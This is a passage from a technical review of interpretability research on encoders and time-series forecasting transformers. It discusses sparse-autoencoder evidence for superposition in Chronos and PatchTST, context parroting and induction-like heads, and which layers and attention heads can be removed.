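The neutrino study lies in between. Its direction estimate depends on training, but its second output layer was trained on a frozen encoder, and even a random encoder can give a new output layer useful information. In the pathology experiment, random BERT scored 0.421 and the best pre-trained encoder scored 0.494. Training the second layer on a random PolarBERT would show how much of the layer's success depends on what the encoder had learned.

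### A matched encoder and decoder

These studies compare encoders with language models that differ from them in data, size, objective and attention, so any of the four could explain why a finding fails to recur. A cleaner comparison would need an encoder and a causal model trained on the same text in the same way.

*Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduced the Ettin models, which are pairs of matched encoders and causal models in six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The suite also includes encoders made by training the causal models further to fill in masked words. The pairs were built to compare performance, and apparently no one has yet compared their features and circuits.

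Reusing an SAE directly would fail here simply because the two models in a pair were trained separately. One would instead run both models on the same text, train several SAEs on each, and match features by the tokens on which they activate. The number of matches is hard to interpret without an upper and a lower reference point. Two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same model would give a realistic maximum, and a copy of the encoder with random weights would show how many matches come from the words alone. A second causal model trained with a different seed would show how much two models differ even with the same objective.

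Some features would also differ simply because the encoder has access to the rest of the sentence and the causal model does not. Kong and colleagues' measure of how much later text helps to predict a token could identify the places where this advantage is small. If most features match there but not elsewhere, the difference comes from the extra context. If many fail to match even there, the training objective has probably changed what the models represent.

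Researchers could use the same models to compare circuits. They could run both models on repeated random tokens and look for heads that attend to earlier copies of a token and heads that attend to the token after a copy. The MiniLM result suggests that the encoder should have plenty of the first kind. It is harder to predict whether it has the second, because copying also helps fill in a masked word in a repeated passage, and the encoder can find its match on either side of the gap. Researchers could then fine-tune both models on the same classification task and remove those heads to see whether either model still relies on copying when it no longer has to produce a word. If the encoders converted from causal models keep their copying heads but the other encoders never form them, the starting weights matter as well as the objective.

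## Do forecasting models pack many features into few dimensions?

Forecasting models differ from chat models more than text encoders do, because their input is numbers instead of words. A transformer needs superposition only if it has more features to store than dimensions. Language plausibly has that many features, but a record of hourly temperatures may not. The low rank of time-series embeddings also suggests that forecasting models use fewer directions.

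Two papers seem to give opposite answers. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) trained SAEs on a large pre-trained forecaster and reported that removing a single feature made the forecasts worse in all 392 tests. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) trained SAEs on a very small forecaster, found no sign of superposition, and suggested that standard forecasting benchmarks don't require it.

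### Removing features from Chronos

Mishra studied Chronos-T5-Large, which has 710 million parameters. Its 24-layer encoder processes the history of a series, and its 24-layer decoder then generates the forecast, choosing each value from 4,096 bins. Mishra trained TopK SAEs at six places in the model. Each SAE encoded 1,024-dimensional activations using 8,192 dictionary entries, with 64 active at a time.

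To test a feature, Mishra set its strength to zero, rebuilt the activation from the remaining features, put the result back into the model, and measured how much the forecasts got worse. The measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which suits models that produce several possible futures. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast and $y$ is the true value,

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'| .$$

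A lower score is better. If every draw is 10 and the truth is 12, the score is 2. If half the draws are 10 and half are 14, the score is 2 − 1 = 1, because the spread in the draws was warranted.

Mishra also ran a cumulative test, removing one feature, then two, then four and so on. All the forecasts were for ETT, a group of public datasets from electricity transformers. The runs that tested 64 features used 256 stretches of data and four draws per forecast. A larger run tested 200 features at the last encoder layer, using 1,024 stretches and eight draws per forecast. "Cost" in the table is the increase in CRPS over the untouched model.

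| Encoder layer | Features tested | Median cost | Largest cost | Standard deviation | CRPS in cumulative test, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 5.12 | 7.05 → 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 6.95 | 2.61 → 25.32 |
| 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 2.07 | 3.62 → 2.73 |
| 23, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 0.03 | 3.59 → 3.58 |

Since removing each tested feature made the forecasts worse, Mishra concluded that each one carries information the model uses and cannot recover from the other features. That would be surprising in a forecasting model, because *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* reports that leading models have redundant components in their intermediate layers.

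### The cost of the SAE itself

The larger run at layer 23 doesn't fit that conclusion. Removing any one of 200 features raised the error by nearly the same amount, about 2.37. If each feature carried its own information, removing all 200 should have raised the error far more than removing one, but the error stayed flat.

The likely explanation is that Mishra compared each ablation with the untouched model, although the ablated model also contained an SAE. Let $E(\cdot)$ be the forecast error when the model runs on a given activation, $h$ the original activation, $\hat h$ the SAE's full reconstruction, and $\hat h^{(-j)}$ the reconstruction without feature $j$. The reported cost is then the sum of two parts:

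$$E(\hat h^{(-j)}) - E(h) = \underbrace{E(\hat h^{(-j)}) - E(\hat h)}_{\text{cost of removing feature } j} + \underbrace{E(\hat h) - E(h)}_{\text{cost of using the SAE}} .$$

Inserting the SAE raises CRPS by the same amount whichever feature is removed. If that increase is about 2.37 at layer 23 and the features themselves contribute almost nothing, it would explain why removing any single feature raises CRPS by 2.37 and why removing 199 more changes nothing, since the SAE's error is already present at the first removal. The untouched model's CRPS would be about 3.59 − 2.37 = 1.22, so inserting the SAE would nearly triple the error.

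This is an inference from the published numbers, because Mishra does not report the error with the full reconstruction and no feature removed. One extra run to measure that error would settle the question. Reconstructions also harm language models. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that different parts of an SAE's error raise the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

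The error at layer 23 fell by 0.89 in the smaller cumulative test, but this was probably noise, since the improvement shrank to 0.01 in the larger run even though that run removed three times as many features. Mishra offers another explanation, that some features there may help with other kinds of data and slightly hurt forecasts on ETT, so removing them would adapt the model to ETT.

The results for layer 11 are more convincing. A constant error added by the SAE can't explain why removing one feature there raised the error by 38.61 and removing the median feature raised it by 1.26, or why the error rose almost tenfold in the cumulative test. Some features in the middle of the encoder therefore probably matter a great deal, though the median feature may matter very little once the SAE's own error is subtracted.

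Even so, the exact figures for layer 11 are uncertain because they come only from the smaller run. At layer 23, the standard deviation fell from 2.07 in the smaller run to 0.03 in the larger one. Eight times as many draws should reduce ordinary sampling noise by a factor of about three at most, so something else, such as a few extreme forecasts, must have inflated the smaller run's figure. The same could have happened at layer 11. The cumulative test also ended at a CRPS of 25.32, although removing the worst feature alone had added 38.61. If both tests used the same 64 features, as Mishra's selection rule suggests, removing all of them raised CRPS less than removing that one. Part of the damage may therefore come from giving later layers an activation unlike any they normally receive.

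Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, ran the comparison that Mishra's study lacks. They trained SAEs on PatchTST, a much smaller transformer that forecasts from patches, and measured each ablation against the SAE's full reconstruction. They chose features that tracked a visible property of the series, such as its slope, and paired each with a control feature that was active about as often but tracked the property less closely. Removing features shared by all variables shifted the forecasts 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing their controls. For features reserved for one variable, the ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but only 1.06 and 1.30 on two others. This is modest but cleaner evidence that individual features can matter in a forecaster, though it covers only a few selected features and one training run per dataset.

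### What the labels in Chronos show

Mishra also labeled the features by comparing their activity with known properties of synthetic series, such as trends, seasonal cycles and sudden shifts in level. The share of labeled features rose from 4.9% at layer 5 to 25.8% at layer 11 and 59.8% at layer 23. Mishra describes the last encoder layer as the richest in meaning but less important for forecasts.

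However, the share of labeled features closely follows the share of dictionary entries in use, which was 4.8%, 23.3% and 54.0% at the same three layers. The labeled share is slightly larger at each layer, so Mishra probably measured the two on different data. The last layer may have more labels because its SAE uses more entries, not because its average feature is easier to interpret.

Mishra calls layer 11 a hub for detecting change because 1,024 of its features are labeled as responding to upward shifts in level. Fewer than ten are labeled as responding to downward shifts, although a general change detector should respond to both. Mishra describes the labels as heuristic, and this imbalance is a good reason not to rely on them.

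The usage figures are the closest the paper comes to evidence about superposition. They imply that about 390 dictionary entries are in use at layer 5, 1,900 at layer 11 and 4,400 at layer 23, for activations with 1,024 dimensions. This increase with depth fits Yu and colleagues' finding that Chronos activations spread into more directions in later layers. But having more active entries than dimensions doesn't prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers choose the width of the dictionary, which is not the number of features in the model.

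### A forecaster with one layer

Yıldırım studied superposition more directly, starting from the old puzzle of why a simple linear model called DLinear often matches transformers on forecasting benchmarks. One explanation could be that transformers owe their success with language partly to superposition, and forecasting doesn't require it.

Yıldırım trained a separate single-layer PatchTST for each combination of eight datasets and four forecast lengths. Each model's residual stream had between 16 and 128 dimensions, and the hidden layer of its feed-forward network had twice as many neurons. The models for the four ETT datasets had 16 dimensions and 32 neurons.

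The SAEs read the feed-forward neurons and came in three sizes, with half as many entries as neurons, equally many, or four times as many. Yıldırım then applied three tests:

1. Replace the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see whether a larger dictionary gives better forecasts. If many features share the neurons, it should.
2. Count the entries in the largest dictionary that never become active. If there are few hidden features to find, many entries should stay unused.
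3. Make each of the ten most active features five times as strong and measure how far the forecasts move.

The forecast error differed by only 0.214 percentage points on average between the largest and smallest dictionaries. Amplifying the top features moved the forecasts by about 0.031 standard deviations of the data on average and 0.061 at most. For comparison, the hourly ETT forecasts are typically off by about 0.6.

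### Problems with the three tests

A larger dictionary can improve forecasts only if the neurons affect the forecasts. Yıldırım removed the feed-forward network completely and reported in an appendix how much the squared error rose. The table compares that increase with the effect of the SAEs for six of the 32 models.

| Dataset and steps forecast | Neurons | Error increase without the feed-forward network | With smallest SAE | With largest SAE | Unused entries in largest SAE |
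|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 96 | 256 | 131.4% | 3.28% | 2.89% | 4.1% |
| Weather, 96 | 128 | 55.2% | 0.42% | 0.23% | 0.2% |
| Traffic, 336 | 192 | 12.3% | 2.99% | 1.23% | 65.8% |
| Exchange rates, 96 | 32 | 14.1% | 0.98% | 0.93% | 7.0% |
| ETTh1, 96 | 32 | 7.0% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 4.7% |
| ETTm1, 96 | 32 | 1.2% | 0.37% | 0.28% | 1.6% |

On ETTm1, deleting the entire feed-forward network raised the error by 1.2%, so no dictionary could have made much difference there, with or without superposition. Half of the 32 models are for ETT datasets, and removing the network from them never raised the error by more than 8.3%. The average of 0.214 therefore gives a lot of weight to models that could not have shown an effect.

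Electricity and Weather provide much better evidence for Yıldırım's view. On Electricity, the neurons clearly matter, yet an SAE with 128 dictionary entries for 256 neurons preserved 97.5% of their contribution, and one with 1,024 entries preserved only slightly more, 97.8%. The forecasts apparently depend on fewer features than there are neurons.

A larger dictionary did help on Traffic. At 336 steps, the largest SAE preserved 90% of the network's contribution and the smallest 76%. Traffic accounts for nearly half of the differences that make up the average of 0.214. The larger dictionary gave lower errors at all four forecast lengths on both Traffic and Electricity, though the gains on Electricity were tiny. These two datasets also had the widest models, so any sign of extra features appears in those models.

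The count of unused entries doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the large dictionaries "remain largely inactive". On seven of the eight datasets, at most 7% of the entries were unused. Only Traffic had many unused entries, between 55% and 66% at three of its four forecast lengths. Yıldırım acknowledges that most entries were active on most datasets, but argues that they can't be important because they don't improve the forecasts. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends on the dictionary comparison and the amplification test, not the count.

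The count would be hard to interpret in any case, because an SAE often uses however many entries it has. Liu and Xie trained SAEs with 2,048 entries on PatchTST models for three of the same ETT datasets. With the older sparsity penalty, which Yıldırım also used, 0% to 2.5% of the entries went unused. Their models and measurement points were not identical to Yıldırım's, but PatchTST is unlikely to need 2,000 features for data that a dictionary of 16 entries can handle.

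Yıldırım's SAEs were also extremely sparse. On Traffic at 336 steps, the smallest averaged 0.3 active features per patch, so most patches activated none. Weaker sparsity penalties led to more active features, and with the weakest, the largest Electricity dictionary had 176 active at once instead of about two. But Yıldırım does not report forecast errors for these settings, so it is unknown whether a larger dictionary would help more under a weaker penalty.

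The amplification test provides little evidence for or against superposition, because a feature can share its dimensions with others whether its effect on the forecast is large or small. Mishra's ablations have the same limitation, since a feature with its own dimension could be just as important as one that shares.

Yıldırım looked for superposition in the feed-forward neurons, where a negative result is more likely. These neurons outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by two to one, so features have the most room there. Finding superposition despite this room would suggest that it also occurs in narrower places, but not finding it is only weak evidence about the residual stream, where Mishra trained most of the SAEs. The negative result therefore does little to support Yıldırım's claim that it is informative about the whole network.

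A negative result also depends on how well the SAE finds features that exist. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of those found only three. The TopK design that Mishra used recovered nearly all the features in the simplest setting but only 43% in a harder one. None of the four is the penalty-based design that Yıldırım used, but an SAE's failure to find features is only weak evidence that they are absent.

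### Evidence from other forecasting models

Several other studies found readable features in pre-trained forecasters, as Mishra did. Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models*, used SAEs to find sparse features that match coherent patterns over time. Yıldırım identifies the model they studied as Chronos-2, a newer forecaster from the same family. *TimeSAE* reports that an SAE for the pre-trained model MOMENT-1-large explained 79% of the variance, and that changing individual features shifted the forecasts predictably.

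These results suggest that SAEs work on more than one pre-trained forecaster, but not that the forecasters use superposition, because an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when superposition is very unlikely. Liu and Xie's SAEs reconstructed DLinear's activations with lower error than PatchTST's on the same dataset. Superposition is useful only if a model has a nonlinear step to filter out the interference between overlapping features, like setting negative values to zero in the example of three features in a plane, and DLinear has no such step. Heap and colleagues also found that SAEs extract readable features from random transformers, which is another reason to look for evidence beyond readability.

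Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, used linear probes instead of SAEs. They generated series with seven known kinds of structure, such as trends, level shifts, changes in variance and sums of sine waves, and trained the probes to predict the settings used to generate each series from the activations of Chronos and MOMENT. In both models, the probes could decode trends and level shifts by about the second layer. Changes in variance became easier to decode in deeper layers. Frequencies and stretched or compressed waves were the hardest to decode at any depth.

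Their experiments with mixtures are more relevant to superposition. When they combined two kinds of structure in one series, the activation for most pairs was nearly parallel to the sum of the activations for the separate series (cosine similarity close to 1). But probes trained on the separate series did worse on the mixtures, which Pandey and colleagues call interference between concepts.

Superposition predicts interference because activating two overlapping features distorts the reading of each, as it did in the plane. But the interference could also come from rescaling. Chronos rescales each series before processing it, so adding a large level shift to a small wave makes the wave smaller in the model's input. The high cosine similarities could also come from a large component that all activations share. Subtracting the average activation first would rule this out. Seven concepts are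 also far too few to fill a model with hundreds of dimensions, so the study can't show that the model has too few dimensions to represent its features separately.

A property that a probe can read from a model does not necessarily affect the forecast, either. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, tested this in nine pre-trained models, including Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM 3. They generated pairs of histories with identical noise that differed in one property, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of a wave. They compared the change in the forecast with the change that the known formula implies. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, a linear probe recovered the property almost as well as a reference method that knew the formula. Yet the median forecast changed by only 46% as much as the reference method's forecast. In three models, a probe could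 read the slope almost perfectly, but the forecast moved in the wrong direction when the slope changed.

The small output may explain part of this gap. Yang and colleagues mostly used forecasts of 16 values, so for any given input, small changes to the activations can affect the forecast along at most 16 independent directions. They found that 99.6% of the change in the activations caused by a new slope or frequency lay in directions with no immediate effect on the forecast. PolarBERT, the neutrino model, also had readable features that did not affect its direction estimate. A forecasting model could hold many features in superposition and still use only a few for a particular forecast. A test like Yıldırım's, which counts only effects on the forecast, would then miss the rest.

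### Clinical time series

Yıldırım suggests looking for superposition in medical data, where a model may have to represent many subtle patterns at once. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) built an SAE for such data in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. They used records from the first 48 hours of intensive care, with more than 130 variables such as blood pressure and lab results. The models they studied predict outcomes such as death in hospital, so they are classifiers, not forecasters in the usual sense.

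In an ordinary SAE, a feature can respond to anything. Yeo and colleagues restricted each of their 1,280 features to a few variables and up to four periods of time. Each period is a bell-shaped window

$$g(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the middle of the period and $\sigma$ sets its length. A feature might cover blood pressure and doses of a drug that raises it during the hours around a crisis.

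Removing features in order of importance worsened the predictions more than removing them in random order. Features from separate training runs were fairly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.72 and 77% overlap in the variables they used. Four clinicians rated the plausibility of a sample of 30 feature labels, giving average scores between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5.

Much of this readability comes from the SAE's design. Without the time windows and the grouping of variables by organ system, the share of features that mostly concerned one system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%, while the features' usefulness for explaining predictions barely changed. So the underlying models don't necessarily represent information as neat clinical episodes. The study shows that a specially designed SAE can usefully explain clinical models, which is method transfer, but it doesn't show whether these models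 have more features than dimensions.

### Size, training data or easy benchmarks?

Mishra and Yıldırım disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Mishra showed that some features in the middle of Chronos probably matter to its forecasts. Yıldırım showed that small models can forecast standard benchmarks with few features in their feed-forward networks. Neither measured whether a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Still, Chronos seems to have many more features than the one-layer PatchTST, and there are three possible reasons.

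Model size is the most obvious difference, since the residual stream of Chronos is 8 to 64 times as wide. But width alone should have the opposite effect on superposition, because a narrower model has to pack the same number of features more tightly, so a model with 16 dimensions should show the most. Size could explain the difference in superposition only if larger models also learn many more features, and that depends on whether they have enough to learn.

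Easy test data can't be the whole explanation either, because Mishra also tested Chronos on ETT. Easy benchmarks matter more as training data. Yıldırım trained each model on a single dataset, and one layer was usually enough to come close to the published three-layer PatchTST. The exceptions were Traffic, where the error was 5–8% higher, and ETTh2, where it was 5–16% higher. Yıldırım attributes these gaps to not tuning the models for each dataset, but they could also mean that those datasets require more features than the small model could hold.

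The breadth of the training data is the best explanation so far. Chronos was trained on many kinds of time series, so it could improve its forecasts by learning patterns that rarely occur in any one of them. Learning the weekly rhythm of retail sales would not help a model trained only on the temperatures and loads of electrical transformers. Superposition is useful when a model has many features that are each rarely active, as would be the case with such varied data. This explanation remains a hypothesis because Chronos and the small PatchTST also differ in size, depth, architecture and how they encode numbers.

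Separating the effects of data breadth, data complexity and model width would require models that differ in one respect at a time. Researchers could train the same architecture at several widths on a single ETT dataset, on a single complex dataset such as intensive-care records, and on a broad collection. They could then train SAEs of several sizes on each model's residual stream and compare every ablation with the full reconstruction. If breadth matters most, models trained on the broad collection should benefit from larger SAEs at every width. If complexity matters more, the intensive-care models should benefit about as much as those trained on the broad collection. If width matters most, larger SAEs should help the wide models whatever their training data.

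SAEs alone would not prove that the extra features were real. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, lists a statistical test for it as an open question. Forecasting has an advantage over language here, because researchers can generate realistic training data with a known number of patterns. They could add 200 rare patterns, each followed by its own continuation, to the training series of a model with 64 dimensions. If the model correctly forecasts the continuations of well over 64 patterns, and if removing the direction for one pattern mainly harms the forecasts for that pattern, it must be storing them in superposition. Running an SAE on the same model would also show how many of the 200 patterns it can find, and so how much weight a negative result like Yıldırım's deserves.

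## Do forecasting models copy and divide work among layers as language models do?

Induction heads let a language model continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. Many time series also repeat themselves, so a forecasting model could similarly find an earlier stretch that resembles the latest values and predict that the values that followed it will come next. Zhang and Gilpin (2025) report in *Context Parroting* that Chronos often uses this strategy to forecast chaotic systems.

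### How context parroting works

Zhang and Gilpin turned the strategy into a short algorithm. Given $L$ values, it takes the last $D$ and measures their distance from every earlier run of $D$ values that doesn't overlap with them:

$$d_s = \left\lVert (x_{s-D+1}, \dots, x_s) - (x_{L-D+1}, \dots, x_L) \right\rVert, \qquad s \le L - D .$$

It then copies everything that came after the closest run. If the forecast has to be longer, it repeats the copied values.

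Suppose the series is 2, 5, 8, 5.1, 3, 2.1, 5.1 and $D = 2$. The algorithm compares the last pair, 2.1 and 5.1, with four earlier pairs.

| Earlier pair | Distance from (2.1, 5.1) | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 0.14 | 8 |
| 5, 8 | 4.10 | 5.1 |
| 8, 5.1 | 5.90 | 3 |
| 5.1, 3 | 3.66 | 2.1 |

The closest pair is (2, 5), so the forecast is 8, 5.1, 3, 2.1, 5.1, and then 8 again.

An induction circuit would treat the same series differently at each step:

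1. A previous-token head marks each position with the value before it. For parroting with $D = 2$, each mark would have to contain the two values before it.
2. The induction head compares the latest value, 5.1, with the marks. It finds an exact match at the earlier 5.1 and attends to the 3 that followed. That forecast is wrong, because the series was falling then and is rising now. Parroting avoids the mistake by comparing two values.
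3. The induction head raises the score of a single next value. The model adds that value to the series and searches again. Parroting searches once and copies the whole stretch, which gives the same result as long as each new search lands one step after the last.

Matching also has to be looser than in text, because words repeat exactly and measurements rarely do. Chronos may put 5 and 5.1 in different bins. A head can still match them if neighboring bins have similar vectors, as they do in Chronos after training.

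Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several induction heads working together could produce parroting, but they base this on the similarity between the two procedures and did not look for the heads. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) provides some support. It found that small transformers trained on synthetic sequences can learn a circuit that identifies the correct lag and copies from it. Parroting also copies from a fixed lag once it has found a match. In the example, every forecast value comes from five steps earlier.

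### Which forecasting models parrot

Zhang and Gilpin tested the copying algorithm on 135 simulated chaotic systems. Given 512 values of each series, it forecast more accurately than Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE, Moirai and the recurrent network DynaMix. This shows that copying works well on such data, but not that any of the models copies. Chronos beat the algorithm when the input was short, so it must use other methods too, such as continuing a local trend.

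The models also fail differently, with Chronos tending to parrot its input and TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt often drifting toward the mean. Zhang and Gilpin attribute much of this to the training objective. Chronos learns to assign probabilities to bins of values, using the same loss as a language model, so training rewards it for producing realistic sequences. TimesFM and Time-MoE learn to minimize squared error. If the next value is equally likely to be 2 or 8, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 5, even if the series never takes that value. This supports the view that the training objective determines what a model learns, although the models also differ in their data, size and treatment of numbers.

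Parroting might also explain why language models can forecast numbers without being trained to. Earlier work found that their error falls as a power of the length of the input. Zhang and Gilpin show that the error of parroting does too, in proportion to $L^{-1/d}$, where $L$ is the input length and $d$ is the fractal dimension of the set of states that the system visits. For $d = 2$, an input four times as long halves the error. Perhaps language models reuse the induction heads they learned from text on this new kind of data. But another forecasting method based on similar past states follows a similar law, so we can't identify the mechanism from the law alone. Removing the induction heads from a language model and measuring its forecasts would be a better test.

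### Sharp and diffuse heads

Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026) looked for the responsible heads in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*. They treat attention as kernel regression, which predicts a value by averaging known values and giving more weight to those from similar situations. For a query $q$, keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$,

$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert q - k_j\rVert^2 / 2\tau\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(-\lVert q - k_m\rVert^2 / 2\tau\right)}, \qquad \tau = \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}} .$$

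This follows from the usual attention formula because $q \cdot k_j = \tfrac12\left(\lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert k_j\rVert^2 - \lVert q - k_j\rVert^2\right)$. If all keys have the same length, the first two terms are the same for every $j$ and cancel out.

The bandwidth $\tau$ determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. With the distances and next values from the table above, $\tau = 1$ gives a forecast of 7.99, almost a copy of the value that followed the best match. With $\tau = 100$ the forecast is 4.65, close to 4.55, the plain average of the four next values. A narrow kernel therefore leads to parroting and a wide one to predicting the mean, the two failures that Zhang and Gilpin describe.

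In a real head $\tau$ is fixed and keys differ in length, so Bao and colleagues derived a more general result, in which the query and key matrices control how sharply attention concentrates on the best match. They also measured the entropy of each head's attention in Chronos. They call heads that concentrate on a few positions (low entropy) "sharp" and heads that spread their attention more widely (high entropy) "diffuse". In some sharp heads the attention forms a diagonal band, where each new forecast value reads from one step later in the input than the previous one did. Copying at a fixed lag would produce this pattern.

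Removing the most diffuse heads left the parroting intact. Removing a single sharp head made two forecasts lose their structure, one of a monthly series from a forecasting competition and one of a chaotic system. In a third example, where Chronos was predicting a constant mean, removing one sharp head changed little. In a fourth, removing six sharp heads, about 4% of the total, destroyed the forecast's structure. These are individual forecasts, not benchmark averages, so they show that a sharp head can be essential to parroting but not how often it is.

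### Are the sharp heads induction heads?

Bao and colleagues gave Chronos a version of the repeated-random-token test, with 32 tokens repeated four times. Of the 144 heads they examined, 12 were induction heads and ten were sharp, but only two were both. They consider this overlap better than random, but an overlap of at least two would occur about one time in five if the two properties were unrelated. Looser definitions of "sharp" raised the share of induction heads that were also sharp to 50–60%, but only about 20% of sharp heads were induction heads under any definition.

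The count of 12 is close to the 13 to 15 induction heads that *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) finds in ordinary language models with 1.7 billion parameters, using the same matching cutoff. However, the two tests may not measure the same thing. As Bao and colleagues describe it, their score measures attention to the previous occurrence of the current token, whereas the original test measures attention to the token after that occurrence. In a causal language model, a head that attends to the previous occurrence can't copy what came next, because that position has no information about later tokens. In Chronos it can, because the heads read from a two-way encoder, where the vector for one value may already contain information about the next.

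Chronos also copies, since some of its heads find an earlier match and its forecasts depend on them. It is unclear whether these heads are part of an induction circuit, because Bao and colleagues did not test whether they depend on previous-token heads in earlier layers. One could check this by patching the encoder so that each position loses information about its neighbors. If the matching heads then stopped finding matches, Chronos would have something close to the two steps of an induction circuit.

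The other models may copy differently. Chronos-Bolt has more heads that fix on one point in the input, and its copying heads are less sharp. On one chaotic series, it had difficulty repeating the input but repeated its own earlier output with high confidence. Bao and colleagues ran the random-token test only on Chronos, because the test doesn't translate directly to models that take patches as input.

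### Removing layers from forecasting models

Bao and colleagues also removed components at different depths in Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Toto and Moirai. In all five models, removing middle layers changed the forecasts least, and removing the first or last layer changed them most. In TimesFM, which has 20 layers, removing every head in layer 10 barely affected the error on nearly all of the 97 test datasets. Removing every head in layer 0 raised the error by at least 25% on almost all of the datasets.

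They then removed many heads at once. To choose which, they computed each head's stable rank from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the product of its query and key matrices:

$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} .$$

Singular values of 4, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of about 1.1, and three equal values give 3. A high stable rank means many directions contribute equally, which Bao and colleagues associate with diffuse heads. The table shows how much the forecasts worsened on two error measures.

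| Model | Heads removed | Feed-forward layers removed | Increase in scaled absolute error | Increase in CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 28% | 2 | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Toto | 29% | 0 | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Toto | 29% | 1 | 8.5% | 8.7% |
| Toto | 43% | 0 | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 28% | 6 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 42% | 6 | 10.7% | 6.4% |

The main result, that 28% of heads can be removed with a loss of about 6%, therefore covers three of the five models. It may also be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose how many heads to keep using the same benchmark on which they report the loss. The choice of heads matters, since removing random heads instead could ruin the forecasts. But stable rank is only a rough guide to that choice, because removing heads with a high stable rank first worked best in several of the most removable layers, and there was no consistent trend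 across depths.

The architectures differ most in how much they depend on their feed-forward layers. Chronos-Bolt kept its accuracy after losing half of these layers, while Toto and TimesFM were much more sensitive to losing them. This may be because Chronos-Bolt has an encoder and a decoder, while the other two have only a decoder. Chronos-Bolt was also pre-trained on the benchmark's data, which may have made its forecasts on that benchmark more robust.

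"Redundant" can mean that a component is unnecessary or that it duplicates another, and Bao and colleagues have better evidence for the first. When they converted the vectors inside Chronos into forecasts after each layer, the forecasts did not improve across the middle layers. They also cite the higher "entropic rank" of the heads in those layers as a sign of redundancy, but by their definition, a higher rank means that the heads' outputs point in more varied directions, so the heads are less alike. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) finds a similar pattern in language models, where middle-layer heads are more distinct from one another than early and late ones.

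Spare attention heads seem to be more common in large pre-trained forecasters than in small ones. In *Less is More* (2025), every head in a PatchTST model noticeably changed the residual stream, while many heads in large versions of Time-MoE and Moirai added almost nothing to it. *The Few Govern the Many* (2025) reports that time-series models still do well without most of their layers if the remaining ones are trained further. It describes the first and last layers as adapters that convert between the series and the model's internal representation.

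### Are the spare layers at the same depth in language models?

Language models also have layers they can lose. *SimDiff* (2026) reports that LLaMA2-7B kept over 91% of its performance after losing a quarter of its layers. But the damage depends on the measure. When Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, removed seven layers from the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, its perplexity on Wikipedia text at least doubled, from 6.2 to 13.1 at best. (Perplexity is the exponential of the next-token loss, so lower is better.)

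Which layers can be removed also depends on the measure. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested about 53,000 combinations of removed layers in four language models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. They grouped most layers in pairs and called a pair critical if removing it alone more than doubled perplexity. Each model had three to five critical pairs, usually the first ones.

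Results varied beyond the first layers. The table compares two ways of removing eight layers from Llama 3.1 8B, both of which replace the missing layers with a simple linear map. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Layers removed | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 68.4% |
| Chosen to keep perplexity low, mostly in the middle | 22.6 | 27.0% |
| A block of deep layers | 39.4 | 67.1% |

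The middle layers were the best to remove for predicting Wikipedia text and the worst for answering questions. Forecast error is more like perplexity than like MMLU, because it measures how well a model predicts what comes next. On that measure, language and forecasting models share only a broad pattern, in which the spare layers are mainly in the middle, although Kim, Yun and colleagues found them in the middle and later layers.

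The amounts removed are harder to compare, because the language-model studies removed whole layers, while Bao and colleagues kept most of the feed-forward layers in their heaviest ablations of TimesFM and Toto. The shared pattern may also be weak evidence of what the models learned, since any deep transformer has to convert its input into an internal form and then into an output. The MMLU result is another reason for caution, as the middle layers of forecasting models may support abilities that a benchmark of average forecast error barely measures, such as responding to a rare event.

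### Does the work go to attention or to the feed-forward layers?

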